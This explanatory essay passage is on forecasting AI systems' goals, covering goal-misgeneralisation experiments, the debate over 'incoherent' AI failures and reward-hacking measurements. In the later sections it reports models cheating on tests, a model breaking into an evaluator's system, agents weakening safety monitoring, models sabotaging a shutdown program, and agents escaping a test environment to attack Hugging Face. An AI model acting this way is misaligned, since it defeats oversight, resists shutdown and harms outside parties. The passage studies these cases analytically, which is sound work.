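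*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that minimises an agent's worst-case regret instead of maximising its average reward. Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result in a level. For the agent that always runs right, the worst regret is the whole value of the coin, even if levels where it misses the coin are rare. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training comes close to maximising the average reward, but not when it comes close to minimising the worst expected regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were also more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the policy that minimises the worst expected regret.

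Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to forecast an agent's goals from its training history. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them again on a different object. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. The training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between these objects. But when the researchers gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often.

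The agents' preferences from the first stage of training often lasted through the second and could stop new ones from forming. The agents' networks have 4.8 million parameters, but Brown and Young built a model that represents an agent's preferences with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them. Even when they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two.

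This is encouraging for forecasters, but the agents were simple and shared one design. The details may not carry over even to similar agents. For example, Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents more than colour did, but colour had more influence in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line there chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

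### Whether failures will have a goal behind them

There may be no goal behind an AI system's failures for a forecaster to find. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hot Mess of AI* that when very capable systems fail at complex tasks, they will often fail inconsistently, in ways that serve no stable goal. They compare such failures to industrial accidents. For example, an AI system might intend to run a nuclear power plant but get distracted by French poetry.

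They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

One task was to repair computer programs. Suppose a repair counts as 1 if it passes a certain test and 0 if it fails, and a model passes in 24 of 30 attempts. Its average is 0.8 and its error is 0.2. The squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. A model that failed every time would have an error-incoherence of 0.

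The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on programming and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. Error-incoherence rose the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions but the same or higher on the hardest ones, though the researchers call this last trend noisy.

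They also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The main criticism is of the measure itself, which can rise just because a model improves. In the programming example, the error-incoherence for a single test always equals the share of attempts that pass. A model that passes 29 times out of 30 scores about 0.97, while one that passes three times out of 30 scores 0.1. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with the multiple-choice version. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores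 the maximum of 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once scores only 0.125.

Graham and colleagues used four other measures of consistency, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree, to reanalyse the answers to the hardest fifth of the general knowledge questions. By all four, the largest model in each of three families was more consistent than the smallest. This is good evidence against the claim that larger models become less consistent on hard questions.

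The finding about long tasks is harder to dismiss. Models do worse on tasks that take them longer, and lower accuracy by itself should tend to reduce error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose. It was also higher in longer attempts at the same question than in shorter ones, even though accuracy was about the same. Perhaps a long argument can make more of the answers to a question look plausible than a short one can, in which case the inconsistency would come partly from the questions.

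Even if the finding holds, the share of a model's error that comes from variance doesn't show how often the model fails. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* describes a hypothetical system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but it makes hardly any errors, so it could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. In an online reply, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence.

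Inconsistent actions can serve a consistent goal, as when a burglar tries a different window every night. A comment on the 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* recommends asking how much a system influences its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. A large company, for example, may waste much of its effort on internal quarrels and still drive its rivals out of business.

Graham and colleagues tried to measure inconsistency more directly. They asked models 175 questions, 20 times each. The questions were clear and either important or easy to answer well, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Another language model then grouped the answers to each question into incompatible positions, meaning that no single agent could sincerely hold more than one of them. Leading models gave the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question. A model that other researchers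 had trained to write insecure code gave about 2.4, and it described five incompatible identities when asked who it was.

The test suggests that a forecaster should be careful about attributing a goal to a model after narrow training of this kind, even if the model often misbehaves. It doesn't prove that leading models have stable goals, because it was designed to detect only obvious contradictions.

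The case for expecting incoherent failures is strongest for long tasks near the limit of a system's ability, and weaker for tasks it can do reliably. That limit has risen a lot since Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in mid-2025. They also worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as other errors shrink. A forecaster would then still need to know what training had rewarded.

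### Cheating by current systems

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares how leading models behave in 17 kinds of test. One kind measures how often agents reward hack, or cheat to get a good score. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1 per cent of the time, and xAI's Grok 4.7 did so 50.9 per cent of the time.

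The gap between these models' cheating rates could come from differences in capability rather than values, because a model that can do a task honestly has less reason to cheat. Suppose that models cheat only on tasks they can't do honestly, and that all of them cheat equally often on those. To reach its overall rate of 62.8 per cent, Gemini 3.8 Flash would have to cheat on at least 62.8 per cent of the tasks it couldn't do honestly. GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat just as often on the tasks it couldn't do honestly, so its overall rate of 0.8 per cent would mean that those made up at most about 1.3 per cent of its tasks. Its low rate would then not be evidence of good values, and it would cheat much more if the tasks were harder.

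Capability probably doesn't fully explain why models cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on tasks that required hacking into a simulated computer system within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but that more capable models did not clearly try more or less often. AISI concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, similarly explains that if training rewards a model whenever its work passes a check, the model may find ways to pass that skip the work itself. To find out how much capability contributes, researchers could compare models on tasks that they can all complete honestly at the same rate.

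Being stuck affected a model's behavior in at least one case. AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test system.

Some models may cheat because they misunderstand the rules. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed. But in some cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took the action anyway. Misunderstanding the rules is a poor explanation for those cases.

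The same doubt arises outside tests. According to ABC News, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. They might have misread the instructions or wanted less oversight. Clearer instructions can sometimes show which explanation is right. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which models sabotaged a program meant to shut them down before they finished a task. The sabotage looked like a desire to survive, but it largely disappeared when other researchers made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task.

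A model's cheating rate doesn't predict how it will do on other tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at resisting prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in material the model processes. Attacks succeeded against it 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 94.3 per cent for one of Nvidia's models. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, says that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. A model with good values could therefore fail this test because it has a false belief about who is giving the instructions.

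Even if a system rarely cheats, it may be hard to predict confidently whether it will cheat during a full day of work. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating at each opportunity, independently of the others, it would have about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, even though a forecaster could be almost sure that it would not cheat at the next one.

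### Next steps and final results

Someone playing chess against a much stronger opponent usually can't predict her next move, since that would require playing as well as she does, but he can still predict that she will win. That prediction depends on her goal as well as her skill. If she were playing a child and wanted the child to win, she would use her skill to lose convincingly.

With an advanced AI system, too, knowing the goal is most useful for predicting the final result, provided the system is capable enough to achieve the goal. To predict the next step, a forecaster often gains more from knowing the system's options and what it believes about them, just as the traveller's map predicted her turn at the fork better than her destination did.

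In a familiar situation, a forecaster can often predict what a system will do from what it did in similar cases, without knowing the system's goals or beliefs. For example, a language model's earlier choices predicted its later ones better than its own account of its reasons did. The past behaviour of the agent that ran right would also have predicted its later behaviour well, as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level.

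A system's past behaviour can mislead in a new situation, because it fits several goals that now lead to different actions. The forecaster needs evidence that distinguishes between those goals, such as the system's training history or a test in which they conflict. It also helps to know what the system believes about the new situation, since an agent that wants a coin will run past one it doesn't recognise.

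Sometimes the options available to an AI system determine the outcome, whatever its goals are. The model that tried to break into AISI's test system did no damage because AISI had built the test system securely. Someone who knew how secure it was could have predicted this without knowing why the model was trying to get in.

Such forecasts depend on how well the forecaster knows the agent's options. *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Someone who knew that the agents wanted the answers could have predicted that they would search for them, but to predict where, that person would also have needed to know that there was a way out and where the agents thought the answers were.
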